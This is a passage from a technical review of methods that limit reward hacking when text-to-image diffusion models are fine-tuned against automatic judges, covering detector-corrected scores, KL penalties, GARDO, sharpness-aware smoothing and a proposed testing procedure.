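| ORM | 0.603 | 1.000 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.788 | 0.438 |

HPS and ORM score the faulty picture higher, and Grounding DINO scores the two equally, so no sum of these three scores with positive weights can give the clean picture a higher total. Adding ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues built to detect artifacts, is not enough if all four scores have equal weight, because the clean picture then gets 2.52 in total and the faulty one 2.63. For the clean picture to score higher, a judge that detects the fault needs enough weight to outweigh the others.

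Ban and colleagues dealt with this problem by letting some judges cancel part of another's score. They combined their preference judge with a prompt-following score, the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt that a picture satisfies. Gemini had written 182,000 such questions for 10,000 prompts. A similar score penalized unwanted additions, but only for prompts that left little creative freedom. For example, an Impressionist picture of a road may reasonably include flowers, but a minimalist picture should not have extra objects.

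They then added detectors for specific kinds of reward hacking that they had observed. One looks for garbled text that nobody requested. Another compares the new picture with one that the base model made from the same prompt, and checks whether a picture that should look like a cartoon has become more photographic. If $z$ is the normalized preference score and $d$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the corrected score is

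$$\bar{z} = z - d\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a detector finds a fault in a picture, a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. Avoiding the fault earns no bonus. Ban and colleagues designed it this way so that the generator would not learn to satisfy the detectors for their own sake. The final signal adds the corrected preference score to the other two scores, counting all three equally. The researchers also averaged the weight changes of generators trained with different combinations of judges.

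In blind votes by people on the Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1133 to 1202 after this training, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the base model. The score of another generator, Ideogram-4, rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. That gain was only slightly larger than the margin of error. Training with a better combination of judges therefore produced pictures that people liked more in at least one generator that had deteriorated with a single judge.

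Arena runs this leaderboard, employs several of the researchers, and collected the votes that trained their preference judge. The new votes are real human choices, but the voters probably have tastes similar to those the judge had already learned. General votes also don't measure whether artifacts became rarer or the images stayed varied. The detectors only cover exploits already seen. All the yes-or-no verdicts come from one VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, which is also the basis of the preference judge, so these components may miss the same flaws.

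### Early stopping and the KL penalty

The simplest way to limit optimization is to stop training before the damage becomes serious. A developer saves a copy of the generator at regular intervals, evaluates each copy on a held-out measure and keeps the best one. This requires no change to the judge or the training method. But it also cuts off any useful learning still under way, and it fails if the held-out measure does not detect the damage.

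The right stopping point also varies too much to copy from another run. With HPS judges, the collapse began after about 160 steps in *Pref-GRPO*'s experiment and after about 1,200 in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

A KL penalty restrains every update instead of ending the training. To measure the drawbacks, He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval's test of counting, color and position. The table also includes their own method, GARDO. Variety is the average difference between pictures made from the same prompt.

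| Training | GenEval (trained on) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty of 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its variety term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
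| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The third and fourth rows are the best test of the penalty because they differ only in its strength. With the same judge, the stronger penalty turned a clear fall in PickScore and HPSv3 into a small rise and preserved nearly all the variety, which supports the case for weaker optimization. However, the GenEval score was 13 points lower after the same number of steps.

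The comparison is also relevant to the theory that group normalization causes reward hacking. Removing the division by the standard deviation made only a small difference here, much smaller than adding the penalty did.

A penalty can also prevent a generator from learning to do things the base model cannot. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts asking for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without a penalty and to 27% with a penalty of 0.01, but only to 9% with a penalty of 0.04. On the counts used in training, accuracy reached 77% without a penalty but only 41% with the stronger one.

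The penalty slows the decline in other scores but doesn't prevent it, so a developer still has to decide when a higher GenEval score is no longer worth the loss. In a further experiment, He and colleagues used DiffusionNFT with a penalty of 0.04. After 400 steps, the generator scored 0.72 on GenEval and 22.54 on PickScore, compared with the base model's PickScore of 22.40. After 1,200 steps, GenEval had risen to 0.90, but PickScore had fallen to 21.96, and the HPSv3 and aesthetic scores had also fallen since step 400.

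### A penalty for suspicious pictures only

He and colleagues designed GARDO to avoid most of this drawback. They reason that a penalty is useful only where the judge's score is wrong. If the judge correctly prefers one picture to another, the penalty just slows learning. GARDO therefore tries to identify the pictures whose scores are too high and applies the KL penalty only to those.

For each picture, the program calculates the share of other pictures in the batch that it outscores according to the training judge. It does the same with two auxiliary judges, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor, and takes the average of their two shares. The difference measures how suspicious the score is:

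$$U = w_{\text{training}} - \frac{w_{\text{ImageReward}} + w_{\text{aesthetic}}}{2}$$

Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on legible lettering, but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on the aesthetics predictor. Its $U$ is 0.90 − 0.25, or 0.65. At the start of training, the 10% of pictures with the highest $U$ receive the penalty. That share grows when disagreement between the judges becomes unusually high and shrinks when it becomes unusually low.

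GARDO also measures the penalty against a copy of the current generator instead of the base model, and renews that copy every 100 steps, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. To protect variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from the most similar picture in its group. Negative advantages are left out so that bad pictures aren't rewarded for being unusual.

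On GenEval, GARDO matched unrestrained training and avoided most of the decline in held-out scores. It also did better on the ten-object prompts, with 38% correct. But its PickScore and HPSv3 scores were slightly below the base model's, while the ordinary penalty of 0.01 kept both scores above the base model's. A developer who cares mainly about counting and position would choose GARDO, but one who cares more about general appearance might prefer the ordinary penalty, even though it is slower.

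He and colleagues also trained for legible lettering, with similar results. After 600 steps, GARDO's lettering score reached 0.92, compared with 0.93 for unrestrained training and 0.86 for the ordinary penalty of 0.01. After 1,400 steps, GARDO's score rose to 0.96, but GenEval, PickScore, HPSv3 and variety all fell a little.

This slow decline is what one would expect from resetting the reference. Suppose the penalty applied to every picture and training reached the optimum before each reset. Each round would multiply the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, where $r$ is the judge's score. After $n$ rounds the result would be

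$$p_n(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the same as a single round with a penalty of only $\beta/n$. Real training falls short of the optimum in each round, but resets still weaken the hold of the base model over time. GARDO therefore needs a stopping point too.

Only automatic judges assessed GARDO, and some of them were not independent of its training. ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor helped decide which pictures received the penalty, so their scores are not fully held out. DINOv3, the network that measured variety, also supplied the variety term in training. PickScore and HPSv3 had no role in training, so they are better evidence. When He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, the variety score fell to 14.57, a third below the base model's, although GenEval reached 0.95 and both PickScore and HPSv3 rose.

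Although GARDO restrains optimization, it still depends on good judges. If the training judge and both auxiliary judges overrate a glowing orange tennis court, $U$ stays low and GARDO does not penalize the picture. This is a realistic risk when the training judge is HPS, because training on HPS also raises aesthetic scores. He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 and report better held-out scores than with Flow-GRPO, but those scores would not reveal an error that all the judges share.

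### Smoothing the judge's score

Hong and colleagues note that some researchers suspect gradient-based methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are especially prone to reward hacking. Following the gradient can lead the generator to make small changes that raise the score without improving the image for a human viewer.

At the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, proposed a remedy that leaves the judge's weights alone. They replace the score of a picture with the lowest score in its immediate neighborhood:

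$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the picture and $\rho$ limits its size. Suppose one picture scores 0.9, but slight changes reduce its score to 0.5, while another scores 0.7 and stays at 0.7 under similar changes. The smoothed scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so training now favors the second picture.

Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the program approximates it. It generates a picture, calculates which small change would lower the score fastest, and makes that change. It also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It then calculates the training update from this worsened picture and worsened generator, and applies the update to the original weights. The extra gradient calculations make each step require more computation.

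Kim and Sim added this procedure to four existing methods, with HPSv2 as the training judge. The table gives some of their results on HPSv2's test prompts.

| Generator and training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
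| ReFL with smoothing | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, base model | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| ReFL with smoothing | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.168 |

Smoothing raised the held-out scores in every case shown. The largest gain came with AlignProp, which had barely raised the training score without smoothing, so part of the benefit may come from more effective optimization rather than from less reward hacking. The differences were small on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Unlike a KL penalty, smoothing also raised the training score, so it is better described as correcting the judge than as restraining training.

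Kim and Sim also had 17 people compare pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 with and without smoothing. The evaluators preferred the smoothed versions for visual quality in 57% to 65% of comparisons and for agreement with the prompt in 57% to 68%, depending on the generator and method. Kim and Sim describe this study as too small for firm conclusions.

One proposed explanation is that judges are least reliable where small changes to a picture cause large changes in the score. In one training run, this sensitivity rose as PickScore and ImageReward fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. But many quantities change steadily during training, and any two of them will correlate even if neither causes the other.

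Smoothing should work best against narrow errors. If a judge steadily gives higher scores to stronger color, the score near any given picture is roughly linear, $r(x) = g \cdot x$, and the smoothed score is $g \cdot x - \rho\|g\|$. The subtracted term is constant, so the gradient is unchanged and training still pushes toward stronger color. This suggests that smoothing would do little about a preference for attractive faces or white people, because such preferences extend over many pictures.

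### A test procedure before and during training

These findings suggest a five-step procedure. Researchers have tried several parts of it separately, but the combination is an inference from their results.

1. Before training, test the judge on pairs for each intended property. The list might include correct counts, sound anatomy, natural color, clothed figures and the requested mood. The two pictures in a pair should have the same prompt and differ mainly in that property. Right, wrong and tied verdicts need separate counts. With 100 untied pairs, a judge that guesses gets 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a test of this size can expose a very weak judge but not rank two decent ones. Some prompts should ask for what most people like less, such as a sad face. For race and gender, the test should use matched pictures that deserve equal scores. Researchers have tested this step,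 and such pairs have revealed failures on artifacts, safety, mood and demographic bias.

2. Test the judge on pictures from a partly optimized generator. A developer can run a short training session with little or no restraint, save pictures along the way, and have people compare early and late pictures for the same prompts. If the judge prefers the late pictures and people prefer the early ones, it has an error that training can reach. At the pace that He and colleagues report, 49 seconds per step on eight GPUs, a trial of 400 steps takes about five and a half hours. Ban and colleagues used a related approach when they built detectors for faults that they had observed under optimization. It is an inference that accuracy on these pairs would predict the outcome of a full run better than accuracy on ordinary pairs.

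3. Choose held-out judges that make different mistakes. The pairs from the first two steps show which judges share a blind spot with the training judge. At least one judge should have no role in the training score, the penalty or any detector. Many experiments have shown that held-out judges can reveal reward hacking, but three of them missed the decline in prompt-following after FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2. Choosing them by their errors on test pairs is a reasonable response to that failure, but it remains untested.

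4. Collect blinded human ratings at regular intervals. Raters should see the base model's picture and the current generator's picture in random order, without knowing which is which. They should answer separate questions about prompt-following, structure, realism and appeal. With 200 independent comparisons, a 57% preference is about two standard errors from an even split. Raters also need to see sets of pictures from the same prompt, because a single pair cannot show a loss of variety. Researchers have often used human ratings to assess finished generators. Using them repeatedly during training is an extension of that practice.

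5. Set a stopping rule before training begins. For example, training could pause when raters find the current pictures worse than the base model's on any required property, then stop if a second check with new pictures confirms it. The second check matters because testing many properties many times will produce some false alarms. The developer then returns to the last version that passed. Ba and colleagues used GPT-4o's checks to trigger such a return automatically, but only as one part of a larger method, so its separate effect is unknown. A rule based on human ratings is an inference. Choosing the best of many saved versions also favors lucky results, so the chosen one needs a final human test on prompts that played no part in the choice.
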